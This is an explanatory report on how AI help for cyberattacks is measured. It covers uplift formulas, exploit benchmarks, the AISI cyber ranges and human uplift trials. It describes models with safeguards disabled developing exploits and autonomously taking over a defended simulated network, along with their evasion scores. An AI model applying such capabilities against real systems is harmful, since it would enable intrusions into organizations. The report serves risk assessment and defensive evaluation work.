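# Practitioner skepticism and benchmark evidence on AI help for cyberattacks: which sources should guide threat assessments

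## What the two sides are claiming

Governments, artificial intelligence (AI) companies and corporate security teams need to judge how much AI helps people break into computer systems. They can draw on laboratory tests of AI models, experiments with human participants, the work of professional testers, records of real attacks, and expert estimates. In late 2026, the laboratory tests and the records of real attacks seemed to contradict each other.

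The AI Security Institute (AISI) is the UK government body that tests advanced AI models. On December 1, 2026, it reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that two OpenAI models, with their safeguards disabled, had taken over a well-defended simulated company network without human help in every completed run. A week earlier, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cyber defense agency, had described a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks but had not seen attackers use new weaknesses (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*).

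*Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an essay published in spring 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, made a stronger form of the skeptical case. It called fears of autonomous AI attacks understandable but misplaced, and said that AI had made existing methods faster, cheaper and more accessible while human operators still directed nearly every real intrusion. The essay predates the AISI result by several months, though the NCSC's description of the attacks in November is similar to the essay's.

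This dispute is partly about facts, but it also arises because people use the same few words for different quantities.

### Tests, attackers and defenders

A capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge is a self-contained hacking puzzle in which the solver has to retrieve a hidden string of text, the flag. Because a program can check the answer, CTF challenges are convenient for benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing AI models. The weakness of CTF challenges is that each one tests a skill in isolation. Ghanem (2025) added in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that the puzzles lack realism, have limited complexity, and poorly represent the monitoring that a real defender would have in place.

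AISI turned to cyber ranges for these reasons. These are simulated networks in which an attacker must chain many steps to reach a goal. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimated a human would need 20 hours to finish it. A model can do well on every separate skill and still fail a range, because a range also requires keeping track of earlier findings and recovering from mistakes over a long task.

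Results depend as much on how people use a model as on the test. A chatbot only gives advice, and a person decides what to do and types the commands, so the user's own skill still limits what gets done. An agent runs tools and commands by itself over many steps. The same model can serve as either, but a result for one is weak evidence about the other.

Attackers also do different kinds of technical work. Vulnerability discovery means finding a weakness in software, and exploit development means turning a known weakness into working unauthorized access. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) counts both among the expensive stages that have limited complex attacks to well-resourced groups; discovering a weakness that the software's maker does not know about can take an expert months. But attackers can often skip discovery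 because many organizations leave published weaknesses unrepaired. A finding that attackers use only familiar weaknesses is therefore some evidence about discovery, but very little about how quickly or cheaply they now develop exploits.

The other side consists of practitioners, who test, defend or investigate real systems for a living. Some carry out penetration tests, in which they search a particular system for weaknesses with its owner's agreement. Others work in red teams, which organizations hire to test their systems by attacking them, often without warning the staff who are supposed to notice. Those staff, and any automated systems that respond to an intrusion while it is under way, are called active defenders, and many AI tests don't include any.

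Practitioners also produce threat intelligence, which is information about real attackers and their methods. Rodriguez and colleagues used a dataset from Google's security firm Mandiant that came from responding to breaches, monitoring networks and researching adversaries. Such data contains little about attacks that nobody detected.

### Uplift

The central term in the debate is "uplift." *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids it as a main label, partly because it implies an improvement that the evidence may not support. Its meaning also varies by field. AI safety researchers usually mean a gain in human capability that may create or increase a risk, while human performance researchers mean any measurable gain from access to AI.

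Here uplift is the change in what an attacker achieves with AI, compared with the same attacker without it. For a given attacker and a given target:

Uplift = P(success with AI) − P(success without AI)

P stands for probability. The attacker and the target have to stay the same on both sides of the minus sign, or the difference will include changes in skill or in defenses. Uplift can also be negative, for example when an attacker loses time on a model's wrong advice.

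Researchers can estimate the difference with a randomized trial. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (2026), a study by the research organization RAND, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues gave AI access to half of 157 participants. On the easiest series of tasks, access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. Most of the study's estimates for completing a whole attack were too uncertain to distinguish from chance.

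Uplift can also take the form of a ratio. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, define efficacy uplift this way:

Efficacy uplift = P(success with AI) ÷ P(success without AI)

Percentage-point differences and ratios can rank the same cases in opposite order. Suppose AI raises a novice's chance of success from 1 to 3 percent and an expert's from 60 to 75 percent. The expert gains 15 percentage points and the novice only 2, but the novice's chance triples while the expert's grows by a quarter. The difference gives the number of extra attacks that succeed per hundred attempts. The ratio shows how much harm grows relative to its old level, but it is undefined when nobody succeeds without AI and unstable when very few do.

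AI may also help attackers by letting them launch more attacks, even if each attack is no more likely to succeed. Murray and colleagues call this volume uplift. They define it as the total number of attempts (attackers times attempts per attacker) with AI, divided by the total without AI.

All of these measures compare two situations. A cyber range run by an agent, by contrast, measures only the agent's own success rate. AISI's December test was of this kind, and Zorz (2026) noted in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that it did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

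The agent's own success rate still sets a minimum for uplift. An attacker who can hand the whole job to an agent should succeed at least about as often as the agent does, so the attacker's uplift is at least the agent's success rate minus the attacker's rate without AI. If an agent succeeds 70 percent of the time, a novice who would otherwise succeed 2 percent of the time gains at least 68 percentage points. For an expert who already succeeds 90 percent of the time, the minimum is negative and therefore uninformative, although the expert may save days of work. The reasoning holds only if the attacker can get the same model with the same safeguards removed, and only for targets that resemble the one in the test.

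RAND's own follow-up shows how much the two kinds of result can differ. In the trial, participants almost never solved the harder challenges, even with eight hours and the help of leading 2025 chatbots. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code, a tool that runs Anthropic's models as agents, solved each of the same challenges in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. It needed only simple instructions and a little human help when a process hung. The researchers did not run a new trial with novices, so they did not measure uplift directly. But by the reasoning above, uplift on those challenges must have become large for anyone able to install the tool. The trial's weak results describe people using chatbots in 2025 and should not be applied to people using agents.

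AI companies have built the same difference into their safety rules. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) classifies Google DeepMind's threshold for dangerous cyber capability as uplift-based, because it compares harm with a world without generative AI, and OpenAI's as capability-based. A model can reach OpenAI's highest level, Critical, by developing working exploits for previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human intervention. An agent's solo result therefore bears directly on OpenAI's threshold, while applying DeepMind's also requires evidence of what attackers could do without the model.

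### The four factors of harm

Uplift in the chance of success is only one way for AI to increase harm. Murray and colleagues, whose study comes from the research organization SaferAI, break the risk from each type of attack into four factors:

Expected yearly harm = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × damage per success

An actor here is a person or group that carries out this type of attack. Anterola and colleagues use the same structure but merge the first two factors into one, the yearly volume of attacks. In both versions, the harm due to AI is the total harm with AI minus the baseline, which is the total harm if attackers got no meaningful help from AI.

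Because the factors multiply, modest increases in each can greatly increase total harm. In an invented case, 100 groups each make 10 attempts a year, 5 percent of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. That makes 1,000 attempts, 50 successes and $10 million of expected harm. If AI raises each factor by 30 percent, 130 groups make 13 attempts each, 6.5 percent of attempts succeed, and each success costs $260,000. That makes 1,690 attempts, about 110 successes and $28.6 million of expected harm, which is about 2.9 times the original amount (1.3 to the fourth power).

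Anyone looking at only one factor would miss most of this. A trial the size of RAND's could not distinguish a 6.5 percent success rate from a 5 percent one. An incident responder might find nothing unusual in any single break-in, even if the number of break-ins had more than doubled.

An attack usually fails if any necessary step fails, so its probability of success is the product of the probabilities for each step. Ten steps that each work 90 percent of the time give an attack that succeeds about 35 percent of the time. If each step improves to 95 percent, the attack succeeds about 60 percent of the time, an efficacy uplift of 1.7. But if one necessary step stays at 5 percent, the attack can't succeed more than 5 percent of the time, however good the AI is at the other nine. High scores on isolated skills can therefore understate or overstate the danger, depending on whether the tests include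 the step that holds attackers back.

The factors in the equation influence one another. Murray and colleagues point out that a higher success rate may attract more attackers. Newcomers may also be less skilled than the groups already active, so the average success rate could fall as the number of actors rises. Multiplying uplift figures from separate studies can therefore give a wrong total. The result is also an average, so a thousand small frauds count the same as one rare disaster if the factors multiply to the same total.

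The baseline is uncertain too. Anterola and colleagues use a figure of about $500 billion a year for worldwide cybercrime damage, with a 90 percent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. At the central figure, a 1 percent increase would cost $5 billion a year. But even a 30 percent increase would be far smaller than the uncertainty in the baseline, so AI's contribution is unlikely to be visible in estimates of total losses any time soon, and the evidence has to come from the separate factors.

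### Which source informs which factor

| Source | Number of actors | Attempts per actor | Probability of success | Damage per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks and cyber ranges | No | Indirectly, through the time and cost of a run | Yes, for an AI model in a test environment | No |
| Uplift trials | Indirectly, if novices become able to attack | Indirectly, through time saved | Yes, with and without AI, for people of known skill | No |
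| Professional tests | No | Indirectly, through the labor a test needs | Yes, on real systems, sometimes with active defenders | In part, through what the testers managed to reach |
| Incident records | In part, for groups that investigators identify | In part, for attempts that someone detects | Rarely, since failed attempts often go unrecorded | Yes, where victims disclose losses |
| Expert estimates | Yes, as a judgment | Yes, as a judgment | Yes, as a judgment | Yes, as a judgment |

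Most of the direct measurements are in the probability-of-success column. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don’t Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) similarly argued that research on language models leaves out how attackers operate and what their attacks do to victims when it measures only capability. Incident records cover more of the table but have large gaps, because attackers publish little, mostly about their successes, and victims sometimes keep quiet to protect their reputations. Expert estimates fill every cell only because experts can estimate any quantity, and their knowledge comes largely from the sources in the other four rows.

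Separating the factors resolves much of the conflict of late 2026. AISI's result concerns the probability that an agent succeeds against one kind of network. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of attacks, which mainly affects the number of attacks. The equation has no term for whether a technique is new, because an old method that works harms the victim just as much. The NCSC saw no contradiction. It published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* on November 24 and *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* a week later, on the day of AISI's announcement.

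The two sides still disagree about how likely attacks are to succeed on real networks with active defenders, once attackers have models as strong as those in the tests. The evidence from late 2026 does not settle this, partly because the two sides were looking at different models. AISI tested two of the strongest models in existence with their safeguards off, and no people or AI systems responded to the intrusion on its range. According to Martin, the attacks that the NCSC described relied largely on widely available hacking software, together with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones.

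## What benchmarks and cyber ranges measure

A score on a benchmark or cyber range is the share of tasks a model completed or the number of steps it reached. The testers choose the task, starting information, tools, budget, number of attempts and grading rule, and changing any of these can affect the score as much as changing the model.

### How testers produce a score

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of exploit development built from 898 weaknesses in real software. Of these, 520 came from ordinary programs, 185 from the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from web pages, and 193 from the core of the Linux operating system. An agent received the source code, a description of the weakness and an input that triggered it, and had to use the weakness to gain unauthorized access. Because the agent started with this information, its score is little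 evidence of how well it can find weaknesses.

Each model ran inside a harness, software that runs the model's commands and returns the results to it. Wang and colleagues used general coding harnesses and noted that specialized tools might have raised the scores. The harness can matter as much as the model. Constantin (2026) reported in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* that the US contractor Booz Allen had 18 models try to break into a live network. The only one to finish was Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had at first released only to selected organizations. A cheap harness then closed the gap between the models. An attacker with a good harness may therefore get much more out of a low-ranked model than its rank suggests.

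Budgets limit time, money or tokens, which are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In the ExploitGym tests, agents had two hours per task. When the researchers gave two models six hours, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes, while Claude Mythos Preview kept solving more tasks well past two hours. A tight limit therefore understates the stronger model's ability more than the weaker one's.

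The grading rule also had a large effect. An agent succeeded only if it retrieved a hidden flag by exploiting the weakness it had been given, and a second AI agent checked which weakness it had used. Mythos Preview retrieved 226 flags and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 retrieved 210, a lead of 8 percent. Under the full rule they scored 157 and 120, a lead of 31 percent. The stricter count allows a cleaner comparison between models, but the flag count is closer to what matters to an attacker, who doesn't care which weakness works.

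Some of the 898 weaknesses may not allow this kind of access at all, so even the denominator for the success rate is debatable. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that the benchmark's creators estimated that 60 to 70 percent do allow it. Mythos Preview solved 17.5 percent of the full set, which is about 27 percent of the tasks that were probably solvable.

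Those results came from software with its standard protections switched off. Wang and colleagues then switched the protections on and reran only the tasks each model had already solved. Mythos Preview solved 45 of its 157 tasks again, and GPT-5.5 solved 21 of its 120. Mythos Preview's score on this benchmark is therefore 27, 17.5 or about 5 percent, depending on what the reader wants to know.

The researchers also ran the tests with the providers' safety filters disabled. When they restored OpenAI's normal filters, GPT-5.5 made no progress toward an exploit on any task.

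### One attempt or many

Testers call the chance of success on a single attempt pass@1. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is pass@k. If every attempt has the same probability p of success and the attempts are independent, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds 20 percent of the time fails ten times in a row with probability 0.8^10, or about 11 percent. Its pass@10, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts, is therefore about 89 percent. With 16 attempts, that chance rises to about 97 percent.

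This formula works for one task but can mislead when applied to a benchmark's average. Suppose a model has an average success rate of 20 percent over 100 tasks. If it has a 20 percent chance on each task, ten attempts at each will solve about 89 of them. If it always solves 20 tasks and never solves the other 80, ten attempts will still solve only 20. Testers have to measure pass@k directly, because the average alone doesn't determine it.

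Organizations report pass@k with different values of k. In Epoch AI's inventory, AISI uses pass@1, while OpenAI uses pass@12 for its CTF challenges and pass@16 for its own cyber ranges. Anthropic uses pass@8 for a set of 405 financial programs on the Ethereum network that thieves have exploited. The choice of k makes a large difference, since a model that succeeds in only about 10 percent of independent attempts at a task has a pass@16 of about 80 percent.

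The right measure depends on the consequences of a failed attempt. Someone developing an exploit on their own copy of a program can keep trying in private for as long as their resources allow, so pass@k fits. On a company's network, a failed attempt may alert the staff and make the next one harder, so pass@1 is the better guide. Even pass@1 is too high if nobody was monitoring for attacks during the test.

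### From puzzles to working exploits

The table lists six tests, roughly in order of difficulty. The descriptions and several of the results come from Epoch AI. The other figures come from Wang and colleagues, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, OpenAI's announcement of its model GPT-6 Astra, and *GPT-6 Astra*, a post on noze's company blog.

| Test | What the model has to do | Scores | Saturated? |
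|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Solve 40 CTF challenges from professional-level competitions | Near the maximum (Mythos Preview, April 2026) | Yes |
| CyberGym | Crash real programs, given descriptions of 1,507 past weaknesses | Near the usable maximum (Mythos Preview, April 2026) | Yes |
| AISI's expert CTF challenges | Find and use weaknesses to retrieve flags | None solved before April 2025; 73% (Mythos Preview, April 2026) | Not in April 2026 |
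| ExploitBench | Develop exploits for known browser weaknesses, with standard protections on | 100% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | Yes |
| ExploitBench, rebuilt | The same, with weaknesses from the previous three months | 39.0% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | No |
| ExploitGym | Develop exploits for 898 weaknesses, with standard protections off | 17.5% (Mythos Preview, May 2026); 42.4% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | No |

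The tasks moved closer to real attacks as the tests got harder. Cybench consists of competition puzzles. CyberGym uses weaknesses from real programs, but a model only has to make the program crash, which falls far short of controlling it. ExploitBench gives partial credit across 16 ordered capabilities, the highest of which is full control of the targeted program. ExploitGym gives credit only for full control.

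Models can saturate a test while scoring below 100 percent. About 5 percent of CyberGym's descriptions are too vague to identify the weakness, so Epoch AI treated 95 percent as the maximum score. It suspected that the true maximum was lower, because the instructions do not make clear that only the described weakness counts. When a test is saturated, differences among the top models' scores mostly reflect faults in the test.

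The drop from 100 to 39.0 percent on ExploitBench has at least two possible causes. GPT-6 Astra may have learned about the older weaknesses during training, or the newer ones may be harder to exploit. The published scores aren't enough to tell these causes apart. It is also unclear which set of weaknesses produced the perfect score. The security vendor MindFort describes a set of 20, while Epoch AI described ExploitBench in June as having 41. The 39.0 percent is more relevant to threats from newly discovered weaknesses, and it is still high for work that has long required specialists.

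Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months," as quoted in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*. David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that his company had found the public tests useless by late 2025. Armadin benefits from this view because it sells automated attack testing, but the table supports him on the older tests. ExploitGym and the rebuilt ExploitBench came later and still separated models in the autumn of 2026.

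None of these tests shows whether a model can combine its skills, so Irregular, a company that tests AI models, uses complete attack scenarios in its *CyScenarioBench*. Epoch AI lists success rates on this benchmark of 29.2 percent for Mythos Preview and 36.7 percent for its successor, Mythos 5, both far below the scores on the older puzzles.

### The first cyber ranges

AISI's first ranges tested the same ability on whole networks. One of these ranges, The Last Ones, contains about 20 machines, and the agent starts with access to the network. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing an average of 22 of the 32 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 came second with an average of 16 steps. AISI allowed 100 million tokens per attempt, and Mythos Preview's performance was still improving at that limit.

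The average number of steps a model completes can overstate its progress. The news site TechInformed notes that later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, so a model that averages 16 steps has done less than half of the work. It reported averages of 28.5 steps for the leading US models, 17 for Kimi K3 and 11 for GLM-5.2. The last two are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They matter for threat assessments because users can remove their safeguards.

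A second range, Cooling Tower, simulates a network with operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment. Mythos Preview failed it in April, but it got stuck in the office part of the network, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial systems. AISI then received a newer checkpoint, a version of the model saved later in its development. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10.

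Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the true success rate. The 95 percent confidence interval is about 7 to 65 percent for three successes in ten, and about 26 to 88 percent for six in ten. The two results on The Last Ones therefore can't show by themselves that the newer version was better, but they do show that both versions could sometimes take over a small, weakly defended network without help.

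### Time horizons

Percentages from different tests are hard to compare, so some researchers convert them into a time horizon, which is the time a human expert would need for tasks that a model can complete with a given probability. AISI uses a probability of 80 percent. It timed experts on more than a third of its self-contained challenges and relied on expert estimates for the rest. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

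To calculate a horizon, researchers fit a curve in which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, an independent estimate, uses a logistic (S-shaped) curve and combines five sets of tasks, from commands that take seconds to challenges that take hours. One way to write such a curve is:

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the expert's time, h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1, a model that succeeds half the time on four-hour tasks succeeds 80 percent of the time on one-hour tasks, so the choice of threshold can change the reported horizon fourfold. The choice matters less for the growth rate, because the 50 percent and 80 percent horizons double together as long as b stays the same.

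In November 2025 AISI estimated that horizons were doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months, based on growth since late 2024. Growth from 16 minutes to eight hours would take about 39 months at the first rate and 23 months at the second. The newer estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out. Data from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, implied a similar doubling time of 4.2 months for software engineering, a related but broader skill.

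Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI's task suite can show that their horizons are long, but it is too easy to measure them precisely. Only six tasks took experts eight hours or more, the longest taking 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, which AISI kept low so that results stayed comparable across models. Without that cap, the models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon at all.

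A doubling time also applies only to tasks like those in the suite, which are self-contained and undefended. It doesn't imply that the number of successful attacks doubles every few months.

### How far ahead was Mythos?

Epoch AI's index combines the results of about fifteen benchmarks into one scale. It adapts the group's general capabilities index, which assigns each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a:

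Expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

This makes it possible to compare models that were given different tests, provided that the tests overlap enough. It also shows why saturation hides progress. With a slope of 1, one more unit of capability raises a model's expected score from 50 to 73 percent if its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, but only from 98 to 99 percent if it is already four units above the benchmark. On Cybench's 40 tasks, the second gain is less than one task.

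On this index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 3 to 13 months. On that trend, models would have reached its level around November 2026 instead of April. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval from 1 to 5 months.

Skeptics had argued that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were roughly level, and that Anthropic had therefore exaggerated. Epoch AI found two reasons for the disagreement. First, some testers had used an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. AISI's results fit this explanation. On The Last Ones, GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10 attempts, the same as the earlier version of Mythos Preview and half as many as the newer one. Second, several of the first comparisons used nearly saturated tests. ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which appeared later, showed a clear gap.

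Most of the index's benchmarks measure exploit development, so its results support a claim about Mythos Preview's skill at that task rather than at hacking in general. No unsaturated public benchmark measured vulnerability discovery in source code, and Epoch AI could not tell how much better Mythos Preview was at finding such vulnerabilities on a fixed budget. Companies reported many more weaknesses after they received the model through Anthropic's Project Glasswing, but they also spent much more on looking for them.

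Some skeptics separately argued that GPT-5.5 was about as capable and its release had caused no catastrophe. A capability index can't test this argument, because the argument concerns what attackers did with the model.

### Zero Energy

AISI's earlier ranges contained weaknesses that their designers had planted, but the institute planted no route to the goal in Zero Energy. It spent five months designing, building and securing the range with help from the security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the security architecture. AISI expected the range to remain difficult for some time, but models solved it the first time the institute used it.

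The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. According to Zorz, it has three separate Windows domains for corporate, management and research systems. Its protections include single sign-on, encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators, and software that watches each machine for malicious activity. The agent started on a machine with network access but no login credentials. AISI told it to gain administrative control of the research domain's Windows systems and gave it no further guidance.

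| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure fault ended a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Thesis9 also criticized reports that compared those five hours with AISI's five months of work. AISI's staff spent the five months building the network, and nobody has published a time for human experts attacking it.

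Twelve successes in twelve attempts are strong evidence of reliability in this one environment. If the true success rate were below about 78 percent, twelve straight successes would occur less than 5 percent of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, never succeeded, although AISI noted that more time, more tokens or different instructions might have changed that.

AISI also found that both Astra models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which it had not seen models do in its earlier ranges. Completing a planted attack route shows that a model can recognize and connect known kinds of weakness. Zero Energy is evidence that the newest models can also work out an attack that no designer planned.

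Besides the disabled safeguards and the lack of active defenders, three conditions made the task easier than an attack on a well-run company:

- A Windows feature that protects stored credentials was off, because it worked poorly in the simulation.
- The software lacked security updates from September 2026 onward.
- A configuration mistake let the models reach protected internal systems from the start.

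AISI concluded that the models had effectively started with a foothold inside the network, even though they had no credentials. The runs are therefore good evidence of how well the models can get from a foothold to control of a domain, but weak evidence of how well they can break in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

Other conditions may have made the task harder. The network lacked cloud services, neglected old systems and employees to deceive, all of which give attackers openings in real companies. The models also had no internet access and no human to steer them. AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling." That is a fair description of what the models can do in this kind of environment, but not in a network with active defenders, where the success rate could be much lower.

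### From capability to risk

*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, by Cisco researchers Kamilė Lukošiūtė and Adam Swanda, makes the best-developed case against treating such scores as measures of danger. It starts from the three usual parts of a risk assessment: identifying a hazard, estimating how often it will occur, and estimating its consequences. A benchmark helps identify the hazard and partly helps estimate how often it will occur, but not its consequences.

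How often attackers use a capability also depends on whether it lowers their costs, lets them reach more victims, requires little expertise, and gets past existing defenses. The consequences depend on who adopts it, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible, and whether it brings in people who could not attack before.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example was phishing, the use of deceptive messages to obtain money or access. Language models write convincing phishing emails, yet the FBI saw no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared. An independent count of phishing dropped suddenly that spring, after a provider of free web addresses shut down its program. Lukošiūtė and Swanda inferred that writing the emails was probably not what limited attackers. They also cited the researcher Cormac Herley, who argued that scammers write implausible emails on purpose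 so that only the most gullible people reply. If he is right, a test of how fluently a model writes does not measure how much it would help those scammers.

The example shows that a capability can be real without changing the number of attacks. It is a weaker guide to hacking by agents, because phishing emails were already easy to write before AI, whereas exploit development and long intrusions require scarce experts. Automating that work is more likely to remove a real constraint. Counts of reported phishing also don't show whether each message became more effective, and Lukošiūtė and Swanda acknowledged that criminals might be slow to adopt new tools.

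Their own experiment is now out of date. They asked AI chat assistants 100 realistic technical questions and judged the risk to be moderate. The assistants mostly complied, but their answers were only moderately accurate. None of the questions covered getting into a network or moving through it, which cyber ranges have since tested directly.

The harder tests have addressed part of the critique. Zero Energy required a complete attack on a network with many standard protections. Its median cost of $168 is very low for this kind of work, and many copies of an agent can run at once, which bears on two of the adoption factors. Sperisen and colleagues' retest of RAND's challenges bears on a third, expertise. The Astra models' original research suggests that AI could produce methods that defenders have not prepared for.

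According to Thesis9, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards on and offers a more permissive version only to approved security users. The price of a run in AISI's laboratory doesn't include whatever an attacker would have to do to get a model that permissive.

The objection about defenders remains, and it matters because even a small chance of being stopped at each step adds up over a long attack. Suppose an agent can always complete a 32-step attack when nobody is watching. If defenders have an independent 5 percent chance of noticing and stopping the attack at each step, the agent will finish only about 19 percent of the time (0.95^32). If the chance is 1 percent, it will finish about 72 percent of the time. AISI's ranges can't show which of these invented figures is closer to reality. The Last Ones did not penalize models for actions that would have set off alarms, so they had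 no incentive to avoid detection.

The available evidence suggests that stealth is improving more slowly than other attack skills. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model averaged 100 percent on individual network attack challenges, up from 94 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. On challenges that tested evasion, GPT-6 Astra scored 52 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51 percent. Irregular also found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy in every completed run, so "hardened" evidently covers a wide range of defenses. The evasion scores come from isolated challenges and can't be converted into a chance of going undetected during a long attack.

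Attackers in these tests also can't choose their target. Real criminals can try many organizations and concentrate on the weakest, so an agent that fails against a strong network may still do great harm elsewhere. For such crime, results on The Last Ones may be more informative than those on Zero Energy. Zero Energy is the closer model for a spy who wants one company's research and can't switch to a weaker target.

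None of these tests measures attackers' motives. The testers give the agent its objective, and the scores don't show how many people want to pursue a similar one, what they hope to gain, or whether their existing methods already work well enough.

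## What controlled trials with human attackers found

Uplift is the difference between how well a person does with AI and without it, which a benchmark can't show. Nobody can attempt the same challenge for the first time under both conditions, so a randomized controlled trial randomly assigns participants to a group with AI or a control group without it, then compares the groups. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in skill, motivation and everything else that affects the result, including factors nobody measured. If the groups' success rates differ by more than chance can explain, access to AI is the likely cause.

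Comparisons without random assignment can mislead. The company Hack The Box ran a hacking contest called NeuroGrid, in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not, according to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*. Hack The Box reported that 73.3 percent of the AI teams completed a challenge, against 46 percent of the others. But the teams chose whether to use agents. Suppose AI had no effect, and strong teams succeeded 80 percent of the time and weak teams 40 percent. If 83 percent of the AI teams and only 15 percent of the others were strong, the groups would still score about 73 and 46 percent.

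In another of the company's contests, 17 of the top 25 teams used agents. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* concluded that the people who used AI were the ones who least needed help. The contest results can't show whether that is right or whether AI helped ordinary teams reach the top 25.

### Meta's study of 2024

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) measured how much an AI model helped 62 Meta employees carry out cyberattacks. Half were offensive security experts, and the other half, the study's novices, had technical backgrounds but no such expertise. Each participant spent an hour attacking a practice machine with only a search engine, then an hour attacking a different machine with both a search engine and Meta's Llama 3 405B model. The model ran as a chatbot without safety filters. It had no connection to the machine,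 so participants copied text back and forth.

Each attack had four phases, from finding out what services the machine was running to taking full control of it. Novices completed 39 of 124 possible phases (31 percent) with the model and 32 (26 percent) without it, an increase of 22 percent. Experts completed 6 percent fewer phases with the model. No novice finished all four phases, with or without it.

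Wan and colleagues found no statistically significant difference with AI in how quickly participants completed phases in the two hours. The p-values were 0.34 for novices and 0.75 for experts, above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if AI had no effect.

Wan and colleagues randomized which machine each person attacked first, but the hour with AI always came second, so the study was not a randomized trial of AI access. Practice from the first hour could have made the model look more useful than it was, and time pressure at the end of the session could have made it look less useful. Both machines were easy by the standards of the training site that hosted them.

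After the session, 22 of the 31 novices said the model had helped them learn faster or more efficiently. But people who saved more time with the model were hardly more likely to praise it, and the correlation was below 0.2 on every question. Users' impressions of how much AI helped them are therefore a poor substitute for measuring its effect.

### The RAND trial

RAND's trial, which AISI commissioned, assigned AI access at random. Aguirre and colleagues ran it between September 2025 and January 2026. To study attackers below expert level, they sorted the 157 participants into skill tiers, separating novices from technical participants, some of whom had a cybersecurity background.

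Participants had eight hours to attempt three attack chains, each a series of questions that led through a complete attack. The chains covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and discovering and exploiting software vulnerabilities. The models, which participants used as chatbots, were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

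The 18-point gain among novices and the 5-point gain among technical participants came from the easiest chain. Almost everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI, and most of the estimated effects on completing a whole chain were not statistically significant.

The novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues called this "onboarding" uplift because AI gave people some mix of basic skills and motivation to continue, rather than helping equally on every task. Of the four factors of harm, this help could increase the number of people who attempt attacks, but it increases the probability of success much less if people still fail at a later step.

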